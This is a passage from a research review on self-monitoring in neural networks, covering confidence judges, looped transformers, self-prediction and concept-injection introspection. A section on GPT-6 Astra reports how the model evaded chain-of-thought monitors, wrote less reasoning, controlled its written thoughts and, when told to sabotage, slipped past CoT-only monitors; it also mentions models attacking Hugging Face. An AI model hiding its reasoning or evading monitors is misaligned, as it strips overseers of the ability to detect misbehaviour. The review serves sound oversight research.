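A network with no insight could produce the same curve by always betting on the more common outcome. When the digit network is right 10 per cent of the time, always betting low is correct 90 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent accuracy, either bet is correct half the time, and at 90 per cent, always betting high is correct 90 per cent of the time. This strategy has a type-2 AUROC of 0.5 at every accuracy level. The betting network may have done better than that, but we can't tell from the share of correct bets.

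There were also only ten digits, so the betting network could have learned which digits the other network tended to get wrong, which would be knowledge of the input's difficulty. The digit network never received the bets, so they could not change its answers. Both networks were also feedforward. The experiment is best understood as a design for a second-order judge. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* describes later simulations by Pasquali and colleagues, who applied the approach to blindsight, a gambling task and artificial grammar learning. The betting again improved gradually as the first network learned.

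### Decision confidence in trained recurrent networks

In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) trained a recurrent network on a betting task from research on monkeys. The network received noisy evidence for "left" or "right" and answered after a delay. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing. On a random half of the trials, a "sure" option with a guaranteed reward of 0.7 appeared during the delay. Because its appearance was unpredictable, the network had to process the evidence on every trial.

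The network chose the sure option more often when the evidence was weak or brief, and *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* reports the same behavior in another trained network. A network that judged only the trial's difficulty would also behave this way. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* discusses the same objection to animal experiments, where an animal might decline a memory test just because the pattern looked hard to remember.

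Another result from Song and colleagues is harder to explain by trial difficulty. When the network turned down the sure option, it was more accurate than on trials with the same stimulus strength and duration where that option wasn't offered. If its choice had depended only on strength and duration, it would not have singled out the trials the network was likely to get right.

A first-order account can explain this. Suppose the evidence X is again +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence depends on how far X is from zero. Answering gives an average reward above 0.7 only if confidence is above 70 per cent, which requires X to be more than 0.42 from zero. A system that answers only in those cases takes the sure option on about a fifth of trials. It is correct on 90 per cent of the rest, compared with 84 per cent if it answered every trial. Its confidence would have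 a type-2 AUROC of 0.80 over all trials, even though every stimulus is equally strong. The activity of an example unit in Song and colleagues' network fits this account. When the network took the sure option, the unit's activity was between its levels for the two answers.

The network's confidence clearly affected its behaviour in a suitable way. However, noise made the evidence different on every trial, even when its strength and duration were the same. The network may therefore have been responding to how one-sided the evidence was, which is a property of the input. To check for self-monitoring, researchers could replay identical evidence and disturb the network's state during the delay. If the network then chose the sure option mainly when the disturbance had almost reversed its decision, it would be tracking its own state.

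Song and colleagues also trained a second recurrent network, the value network, to predict the coming reward from the decision network's activity. In a simpler version of the task, its prediction depended on the strength of the evidence and amounted to an estimate of confidence. But this prediction only guided training, and the decision network could perform the task without it. The prediction therefore fails the effect condition, as does the value estimate in the Sokoban agent.

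### Removing a self-model

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built agents with a dedicated component for judging their own answers, then disabled that component. Each agent moved around a small grid, saw one of two cues with varying clarity, and later reported which it had seen. On half the trials, it also rated its confidence between 0 and 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a bet, which gained a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong.

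The agent had a recurrent layer of 64 units and a "workspace" of four memory slots. Its self-model took 89 numbers as input: the 64 recurrent values, a 16-number summary of the workspace, the scores of seven possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. The confidence output depended only on the self-model, while the agent's actions depended directly on the workspace. Phua trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's intended answer would be right.

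| Average of 20 training runs | Self-model working | Self-model set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The network's wiring made most of this result inevitable, though Phua compares it to blindsight. Without the self-model, the confidence output received only zeros and gave nearly the same value, about 0.54, every time. Constant confidence always gives an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy hardly changed because the actions did not pass through the self-model.

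The score of 0.92 is more informative because the wiring did not guarantee it. It shows that the agent's internal activity contained enough information to predict many of its errors. A very small summary of that activity was enough, since the self-model's activity varied in only about two independent ways. This summary predicted errors better than a standard compression of the same size that kept the directions of greatest variation. When Phua disabled the workspace but left the self-model intact, the AUROC fell to 0.49, so the self-model depended on the workspace for useful information.

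Some of the 0.92 AUROC may still reflect the clarity of the cue, which varied between trials. The self-model also received two ready-made measures of uncertainty. Calculating the AUROC separately for cues of equal clarity would show how much of the score remains.

A purpose-built module shows that a monitor is possible and gives researchers a known case on which to test their methods. For example, they could check whether a search through all the agent's units finds the self-model without using its known location. The module doesn't show that a network would develop a monitor without a separate module and direct training on its own errors. In an ordinary network, a monitor might share units with the decision process, so that removing units couldn't eliminate confidence estimates without also reducing accuracy. Failing to separate the two is therefore weak evidence that a network has no monitor.

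Finding a separation between confidence and performance does not prove that a network has a self-model either. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a trained vision network that had no self-model and used a single variable for both its decisions and its confidence. When the researchers scaled the activity of its first layer, an early stage of visual processing, down to a hundredth, the network could still tell stimuli apart well, but its confidence no longer predicted whether it was right.

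Researchers can guard against this mistake by raising and lowering a suspected monitor signal as well as removing it. Suppose they raise a doubt signal and the network declines to answer a question. If they then force it to answer, it should give the same answer as it did before they raised the signal.

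## Interpreting language models that loop internally

Researchers have tested confidence signals mostly in small networks. A looped transformer has a much larger state because it carries a separate list of numbers for every token in its text. With 500 tokens and 2,000 numbers for each, the state holds a million numbers, and every loop can change all of them. Looped models are also harder to oversee. People and other models can check a written chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but they can't read reasoning that stays in the hidden state.

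### Huginn and Ouro

Much of the research uses two families of looped models from 2025: Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, and Ouro, by Zhu and colleagues.

| | Huginn | Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 1.4 or 2.6 billion |
| Loops | 32 | 4 |
| Layers that repeat | A block in the middle | All of them |
| State before the first loop | Random numbers | The text, converted to numbers |
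| Input injection | Yes | No |

In Huginn, ordinary layers first turn the text into a prepared input, e. Each loop then computes

hₜ = S([hₜ₋₁, e] W)

For each token, the brackets join the old state and the prepared input e into one list twice as long. The matrix W shortens this list to the original length, and S is the repeated block of layers. Because every loop receives e again, the state does not have to preserve the text. Ouro's rule, hₜ = S(hₜ₋₁), leaves out e, so the next loop cannot recover anything about the text that the previous one erased from the state.

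Looping saves memory but not computation. Gao and colleagues argue that a fair comparison for a looped model is an ordinary model that takes as much computation to train. For the larger Ouro, that would be a model with about 10.4 billion parameters (2.6 billion times four loops), and for Huginn, one with about 112 billion.

Gao and colleagues' models loop through their layers in a different order from Ouro. With three layers and two loops, Ouro's order would be 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, while theirs is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Their order gave better benchmark scores after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training, but it limits how the model could use information about its own processing. Layer 3 never passes anything back to layer 1 while the model works on a token, so an early layer could not react to a problem that a late layer had detected.

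### Loops that settle into a cycle

The text stays the same while the layers repeat, so researchers can often find a looped model's fixed point just by running it for longer. The result looks slightly different from the fixed points of a simple recurrent network. Suppose the state is one number and the block has two layers. Layer 1 replaces h with h/2 + 3, and layer 2 replaces h with h/2. Starting from 10, the state develops as follows:

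| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 8 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.06 | 4 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 2 |

The block as a whole has a fixed point at 2, but inside it the state keeps moving between 2 and 4. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. They proved that whenever a repeated block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches a fixed point of its own.

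To see whether this happens in practice, Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops each on 256 school mathematics problems. The models were Huginn, the smaller Ouro, the 770-million-parameter Parcae, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to loop. They measured how far the state after each layer was from its value in the last loop. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

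Ouro's drift matters less than it may seem, because the model normally runs only four loops. Each layer still attended to the text in much the same way throughout the first eight loops. Its attention changed substantially only in later loops, which the model had not run in training.

Input injection seems to be an important cause of settling. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights, using the normalisation methods of Huginn, Ouro and the converted models, which keep the numbers in the state at a manageable size. None of the models was stable without input injection. With it, most settled, but those with Ouro's normalisation did not. Ouro's drift could therefore be due to its normalisation, its lack of input injection, or both.

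A simplified version of the update shows why injection helps:

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R

A and B are matrices, and R is everything nonlinear in the block. Without injection, each layer adds its result to the existing state, so the linear part carries the old state forward unchanged. The spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is then exactly 1, and old differences never fade. With injection, A is part of the learned matrix W, and its spectral radius is below 1 if W starts with small enough random weights. One common initialization gives about 0.82 for a large model.

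In trained models, Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.48 for the converted Llama, 0.45 for a converted TinyLlama and 0.52 for a converted OLMo-2. With a radius of 0.5, ten loops shrink an earlier difference in the state to about a thousandth of its size. Blayney and colleagues report 0.24 for Huginn, but warn that the equation does not hold for Huginn or Ouro because both models normalise the state as they loop. Even for the other models, a radius below 1 does not guarantee that the state settles, because R can still push states apart.

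A state can also appear to have settled when only its direction is measured. In one type of random model without injection, the state pointed in nearly the same direction as the late state used as a stand-in for its fixed point. Blayney and colleagues also measured the state's length and found that it kept growing, so they concluded that the state had not settled. Adding a change of length 1 to a state of length 100 turns it by less than 0.6 degrees, so its direction seems almost constant while the state keeps moving.

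Blayney and colleagues proved that as the state stops changing from one loop to the next, each layer's attention pattern also stops changing, so the loops repeat the same work. They also found that each loop often goes through the same stages as an entire ordinary model, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction of the next token. In the converted Llama, the layers before and after the loop handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Huginn's pattern of mixing did not match that of any ordinary model the researchers knew of.

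Settling makes self-monitoring harder. Once the state has reached its cycle, it is the same after loop 20 as after loop 100, so it cannot hold a count of the loops or a record of how hard the problem was to solve. A progress signal in such a model has to act before the state settles, as a halting gate can, or the model has to store it outside the loop.

### What each loop computes

The stages describe average behaviour and do not show which step of a problem a loop carries out. To find out, researchers have trained small looped models on tasks where every intermediate answer is known.

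*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that computes parity with a single repeated layer and input injection. The model runs one loop per bit before answering. It was trained on strings of up to 21 bits and was always right on 40-bit strings. The paper's method estimates how much each training example affects each loop of a later calculation. On the string 0101…, these estimates rose and fell every four loops. The hidden state also nearly repeated every four loops, and almost all of its movement followed one cycle through four clusters.

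The cycle of four probably comes from the input, since parity itself needs only two states. On 0, 1, 0, 1, the running parity is even, odd, odd, even, and then the pattern repeats. A model that processed one bit per loop would therefore repeat every four loops on this string, even if it tracked only the parity and the current bit.

To test whether the four clusters explain the model's answers, Kaissis and colleagues replaced its output layer with a table that assigned a parity to each cluster. The table was right on every alternating string they tried, but a simple clock with four positions could do the same, because the parity of an alternating string depends only on its length. Ordinary 40-bit strings are a better test because the model stops at the same loop on all of them, so a clock would give the same answer every time and be right about half the time. The table was right on about 93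 per cent of these strings, so the clusters reflect the string's content but miss something the model uses to get every answer right.

The same researchers found a possible loop counter in a chat model with 328 million parameters. When they varied the number of loops from 2 to 16, training examples always had most of their influence on the last few loops, and the final loop usually accounted for at least half of that influence. They suggest that the state may represent how far the loop has progressed.

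A simpler explanation is that the effect of a change to the state fades with each later loop. If each loop halves any small change, a change in the last loop has its full effect on the answer, a change one loop earlier has half that effect, and so on. The last loop then accounts for about half of the total effect however many loops the model runs, without needing a counter. Even a real counter would only track how many loops had run, which does not meet the Level 3 requirement of a performance estimate.

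*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a task with more steps. The model reads the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and must report which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. The paper compared a block of four layers looped eight times with an ordinary model of 32 different layers, which has eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs learned to make up to 15 hops.

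| Learning rate | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The looped model thus learned over a wider range of learning rates, but the ordinary model could also learn the task. Both struggled on a cycle of 32 nodes, where the model cannot shorten a long walk by going backwards. The looped model managed six hops in one of three runs and at most one hop in the other two, while the ordinary model never managed more than one.

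The two models reached their answers differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes after every layer to read each node along the route, and scored each probe by its accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary model, on a four-hop problem, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all four became readable between layers 26 and 30.

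Partway through a run, the researchers also replaced part of the looped model's state with state from another run that had started at a different node of the same cycle. These swaps showed that the model uses the intermediate nodes to reach its answer.

The models adjusted their pace to the number of loops they had, so a model with few loops took several hops in each. They could have done this by following a schedule, without tracking their own progress, because they received a signal marking the number of the current loop and the question included the number of hops.

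### Redirecting a frozen loop

The same weights can perform different computations in different loops because the state entering them has changed. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested how much this state controls what a loop does. They trained models with a two-layer block to walk eight steps through a graph, with feedback only on the final answer. One model sometimes advanced mainly one node per loop and sometimes mainly two.

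They then froze a six-loop model, let it reach its answer, passed its state through a small linear map, and ran one more loop. They had trained one version of the map to make the extra loop move on by one node and another to make it move on by two. On new graphs, the one-node map worked 99.6 per cent of the time and the two-node map 98.2 per cent. Without a map, the extra loop moved on by exactly one node in 48.2 per cent of cases.

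The map changes each token's numbers separately, so it cannot look up a link in the graph, and the frozen layers have to do that. In five pairs of models, the steps a map could produce depended on whether training had also corrected intermediate answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the maps select from computations the model has already learned.

This control weakens with repetition. Applying the one-node map before two successive loops gave the right node 93.6 per cent of the time. In a separate test that applied it three times, the figure was 56.3 per cent. When the researchers mixed the two maps over eight loops, the final node was right only 10.1 per cent of the time.

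Wu and colleagues traced the effect to attention. An attention pattern determines where a token reads from, and separate numbers, called values, determine what it reads there. One test copied parts of one run into another. The first run was at C and about to move to D. The second was at A and about to move to B, and its graph linked C to E. If the attention pattern carries the choice of where to look, copying it into the second run should produce E, and it did in 77.8 per cent of cases. Copying the attention output, which includes what the first run had read, produced D in 80.9 per cent.

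They repeated the work on the larger Ouro, lightly trained to follow a letter as people pass it on. The model correctly answered 251 of 256 questions about eight transfers with a linear map before three of the four loops, and none without the map. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 attention heads (the units that each compute one pattern) from a run with the map gave 248 correct answers. Copying patterns from an unrelated problem or from the wrong loop gave none.

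These results are good evidence for Level 2, gated control. The state sets the attention pattern, the pattern determines which stored content the model uses, and researchers can change the pattern without changing the content. The results do not show that the model selects its next step by judging how well it is doing, because in these experiments the researchers made the selection using their map.

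### Whether the loops contain a readable chain of thought

If each loop carried out one step of reasoning, researchers might be able to read the steps in order, much as they read a written chain of thought. The small models give this idea some support, but the evidence from language models is weaker. In 2025, Lu and colleagues looked for such a chain in Huginn by decoding its intermediate states and, according to Sesodia and colleagues, found little evidence of one. Wu and colleagues add that what such decoding appears to show can depend on the layer and the method.

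The logit lens, a common decoding method, applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. This works well when the model stores an intermediate result in the same form as a final answer, but it can miss the result completely if the model uses another form.

Failing to find a chain is weak evidence that the model does not reason in steps. The faster walks in Wu and colleagues' study skip every other node, so a search for one step per loop would find gaps. Sesodia and colleagues' ordinary model solved its task even though probes could not detect any of the route through most of the model's depth. The search is also harder on ordinary text because researchers rarely know which intermediate results to look for.

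A readable chain would also have limited use. In the permutation task, each probe looks for one of 16 nodes at a known position, but someone checking a language model for deception would not know in advance what to look for or where. And an intermediate result is not a monitor signal, because it describes the problem rather than how well the model is solving it.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

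Nobody can yet read reasoning in loops reliably, so developers have to decide how much of it to allow. This became a public dispute on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says an anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is a name for reasoning in hidden states that people cannot reliably read.

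Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, 2026) that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the method and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

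Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means how much a model can compute in sequence before it has to output anything. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible.

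The limit matters because a deeper model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Suppose a problem takes 60,000 layer computations, each depending on the result of the one before. A model 100 layers deep has to write at least 600 tokens, because its deepest results can return to its first layer only through the text. At 200 layers the minimum is 300 tokens, and at 3,200 layers it is 19. Doubling the depth would still leave much of the reasoning in the text, but multiplying it by 32 could remove nearly all of it.

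Outsiders cannot convert the factor in Pachocki's comparison into a number of layers, because the 2023 technical report on GPT-4 does not give that model's layer count. The comparison is also with GPT-4, while OpenAI's tests mainly compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders would need to know Sol's depth to judge how much the change in depth could explain the test results.

Raschka argues that looping does not by itself suppress a written chain of thought. It adds computation before the next token, just as more ordinary layers would. His example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, runs a stack of 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Its developers found that further passes barely helped. Raschka accepts that a model with more passes may need fewer written tokens, but says the same would be true of a larger model.

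His argument works well for two passes but is less reassuring about the precedent. A developer can add loops without adding weights, and some looped models can run more loops after training, so it is easier to increase depth a lot by looping than by making a model larger.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought. The tests build on those introduced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Astra performs a task, and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint affected its answer or it cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both.

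The score is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of true cases and leaves 90 per cent of innocent cases unflagged scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. Sometimes a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained a different, plausible reason for them.

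Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra hid the figures less skilfully.

Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote. OpenAI told the models how to write their chains of thought, for example in alternating capital and small letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When Astra was given a history question and told to think about anything else, it described a desk and a mug and still answered correctly.

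Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also suggested that the length of task Astra could manage without writing any reasoning, measured by how long the task would take a person, had grown about tenfold. The institute warned that this estimate may be too high if the test questions were in Astra's training data.

When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only its chain of thought, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could see everything and was set to flag anything suspicious. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the greatest risk comes from tasks it can do without writing down its reasoning.

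### Whether looping caused the change

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, quotes Pachocki as saying that monitoring is getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

The statement in the system card concerns only control over the chain of thought, not the shorter chains or the greater ability to work without them. OpenAI also found that this control had increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Extra depth could have increased that ability, but so could better training, and the published results don't separate the two.

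| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | Reported from an anonymous source. Pachocki did not deny it, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Stated by Pachocki |
| Which layers repeat, and how often | Not in Pachocki's statement. He said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later |
| Astra's chain of thought is shorter and reveals less | Measured by OpenAI |
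| Looping caused this | An inference. OpenAI rejects it for control over the chain of thought |

The evidence supports a real loss of oversight, but the system card's section on data and training does not describe the architecture, so it is unclear how much looping contributed, if at all. Both sides of the dispute can be partly right, since Astra's loops may have reduced oversight only slightly, while a model with many more loops could still be much harder to oversee.

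Training may reverse part of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. The method substantially restored oversight in models where other training had made the chain of thought less informative, and improved it on three benchmarks in models without that damage. It helps only with reasoning that affects the text. To oversee other reasoning, monitors would have to read the hidden state, which research on looped models has so far done reliably only in small tasks with known answers.

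Developers could measure how looping affects monitoring by training two models of the same size on the same data, one with loops and one without, and giving both the same monitoring tests. A third model, with ordinary layers and the same total depth as the looped one, would show whether any drop in test performance came from the loops or from the added depth. If a model can run different numbers of loops, its developer could also vary that number and record how many loops it takes before the monitor begins to miss things.

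## Testing self-prediction and self-report

Even if people cannot read the reasoning in a hidden state, the network might be able to describe that state. This would require self-report (Level 5), and the description would be useful only if it depended on the state. Self-prediction (Level 4) is easier to check because researchers can compare a network's forecast of its state with the state it reaches a few steps later. Showing that the network uses the forecast is harder.

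### An agent that predicts its own state

In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) trained a small agent to survive on a ring with five pieces of food and two predators. The agent gained 1 point for eating and lost 5 each time a predator caught it. In a harder version, the predators alternated between fast and slow phases, some of the food was poisonous, and noise obscured the agent's view.

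The agent had three recurrent cells of 32 units, which changed at different speeds:

h′ = (1 − α) h + α h*, where α = Δt / (τ + Δt)

Here h* is the newly computed state, Δt is the length of the step (about 1), and τ sets how slowly the cell changes. The three cells began training with a τ of 5, 30 and 100. Xie added three self-monitoring modules, one for confidence and surprise, one for predicting the agent's own state and one for "felt duration". In the add-on version, their outputs were extra inputs that the agent could ignore. In another version, Xie wired them into the agent's decisions and training:

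| Output | What it is | Use in the wired-in version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A value between 0 and 1 | Low confidence makes training favour more varied actions |
| Surprise | The error in predicting the cells' next state | High surprise makes the cells exchange information |
| Self-prediction | A forecast of all 96 state values five steps ahead | Part of the forecast goes to the layer that chooses actions |
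| Felt duration | An estimate of how much is happening | Adjusts how much training values later rewards, as in the add-on version |

Xie trained each kind of agent 20 times from different random starting weights. The table shows the average ratio of food eaten to deaths over 50,000 steps.

| Agent | Standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Modules added on | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| Modules wired in | 1.56 | 1.08 |
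| No modules | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| No modules, larger cells | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 1.21 | 0.98 |

The add-on modules gave no significant benefit, and their outputs hardly changed. In one run, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002. When Xie shifted the confidence value by 0.5, the agent's probabilities for its next action stayed almost the same. Xie argues that the agent learned to ignore the modules because they only repackaged information it already had.

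Another, simpler reason for the constant confidence is that the training loss for that module measured only its surprise predictions, so nothing trained the confidence output to match the agent's success. Phua's agent did not have this problem because it learned confidence from whether its answers were right.

In the harder version, the wired-in agent beat the add-on agent by 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.06). If the two designs were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in about 6 per cent of experiments. But the wired-in agent beat the agent without modules by only 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.67), and the agent with larger cells had the highest average. Wiring in the modules may therefore have helped by removing a handicap or adding capacity, and not by making self-monitoring useful to the agent.

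The self-prediction connection helped most of the three. An agent with only that connection scored 1.04, compared with 0.96 for confidence alone and 0.94 for surprise alone. However, the layer that chooses actions received only the forecast for the slowest cell, whose present state is already a good forecast of its future state. With the starting values of τ, the slow cell keeps 95 per cent of its old state after five steps, compared with 85 per cent for the medium cell and 40 per cent for the fast cell.

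The wired-in agent thus meets the definition of Level 4, but perhaps only trivially. Researchers could test this by replacing the forecast with a copy of the slow cell's present state. If the agent did just as well, prediction would not be helping it.

### Agents with a model of their own attention

A self-model can also describe a system's current state. Neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, which helps control that attention. In 2021, Wilterson and Graziano tested the idea on an agent that had to catch a ball in a noisy scene by moving a spotlight of attention. The agent learned the task when it received a map of where its spotlight was, and did much worse without the map.

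The researchers supplied this map, so the experiment shows that such information can help, but not that training produces it. In 2024, Piefke, Doerig, Kietzmann and Thorat gave a similar agent spare capacity instead of a map. The agent learned to use this capacity to track its attention, and this tracking helped more when its attention was harder to locate. This fits Xie's explanation, since a self-model should help most when the agent cannot easily get the same information elsewhere.

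An attention schema, which tracks where attention is, counts as a monitor signal. It doesn't fit neatly into Level 3 or Level 4 because it is neither an estimate of how well the task is going nor a forecast.

### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Most networks keep their weights fixed after training. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber described a recurrent network that can read and change its own weights while it runs. Every connection has a binary address, so 14 units are enough to address 10,000 connections. When the network puts an address on one set of output units, a special input unit receives the weight stored there. To change a weight, the network puts its address, m, on a second set of units and the size of the change, Δ, on another:

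w′ = w + Δ · g(|address of w − m|²)

The function g is 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so only the chosen weight changes. The network also receives its own errors as inputs. It could in principle improve how it learns, including how it changes the weights that control the changes. Schmidhuber presented this as a thought experiment and reported no results.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version that changes many weights at once. From each input x, the matrix W computes an output y and three instructions for changing itself:

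y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

W′ = W + σ(β) (W φ(q) − W φ(k)) φ(k)ᵀ

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The key k selects where in the matrix to write, the query q selects what to copy there, and β sets the strength of the change. Suppose the key selects almost only the first column, the query selects almost only the second, and σ(β) is 0.5. Every entry in the first column then moves halfway towards its neighbour in the second, so a 0.2 next to a 0.8 becomes 0.5. Because W also computes k, q and β, this change affects how W changes itself next.

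Irie and colleagues compared this self-modifying network with DeltaNet, in which a network with fixed weights changes the weights of a second one. Given a few examples, the two classified photographs about equally well. In another test, the task switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. The self-modifying network then classified 53.3 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4 per cent for DeltaNet.

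The changing matrix is part of this network's state, and its contents determine what it overwrites, which fits Levels 1 and 2. But the network can make useful changes without representing any fact about its weights, such as that they are changing quickly or working badly. Even the network in Schmidhuber's design can change a weight without reading it first. Reading a weight is also not enough to describe what it does. Researchers can read every weight in ARC's 432-parameter network but still cannot fully explain how the network works.

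### Planting a concept in a language model

Researchers can test whether a language model's description of itself depends on its internal state by changing that state without changing the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) uses a technique called concept injection to do this.

To find a pattern of activity for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for many other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. In some trials, he added the "bread" pattern to the activations in one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer.

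Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It often missed weak injections, and strong ones could make it incoherent. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, far below the detection rate.

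To check whether injections simply made the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was normally "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random patterns could also trigger reports, but they had to be much stronger, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

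Lindsey sets four criteria for counting a report as introspective:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims knowledge it does not have |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model has memorised that it is a transformer |
| Internality | The state affects the description without going through the model's own text | A model notices that it keeps writing about bread |
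| Metacognitive representation | The model registers something about the state before describing it | A pattern for "love" makes the model finish "I am thinking about" with "love" |

Level 5 requires grounding, which concept injection tests directly. The fourth criterion, that the model internally represents its own state, is much harder to test. Lindsey argues that answering "yes" when asked about an injected thought takes an extra step, because the pattern for "bread" does not itself contain that answer. This is indirect evidence of such a representation, and he says that his experiments do not demonstrate one.

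In another experiment, he forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the answer an accident. When he first planted "bread" in its activations, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier state. The account was false because the researcher had chosen the word, which shows that a grounded report can still be wrong if the state has been tampered with.

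### Whether models detect the injection or just something odd

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same pattern of moderate detection and no false alarms with many different prompts. The ability came mostly from the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, but that training can also hide it. Removing the directions in a model's activations that are linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a trained habit of denial. Vogel (2025), in *qwen introspection*, saw this habit in a smaller Qwen model, which denied detecting anything when asked in the normal way.

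The most serious objection is that a successful report is ambiguous, because "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials of the original experiment. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding trials in which the model read in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, which could make its state unusual without any injection.

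Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original result when the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", but they also often classified the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Other models failed even the original version. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, almost never reported an injection.

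These results undermine the claim that the models recognise interference with their activations, but they do not show that the models have no access to their states. As Singh and colleagues point out, a system could monitor the content of its state well without knowing where that content came from. Also, the text in the injection trials was the same with and without an injection, so the difference in the answers must have come from the state.

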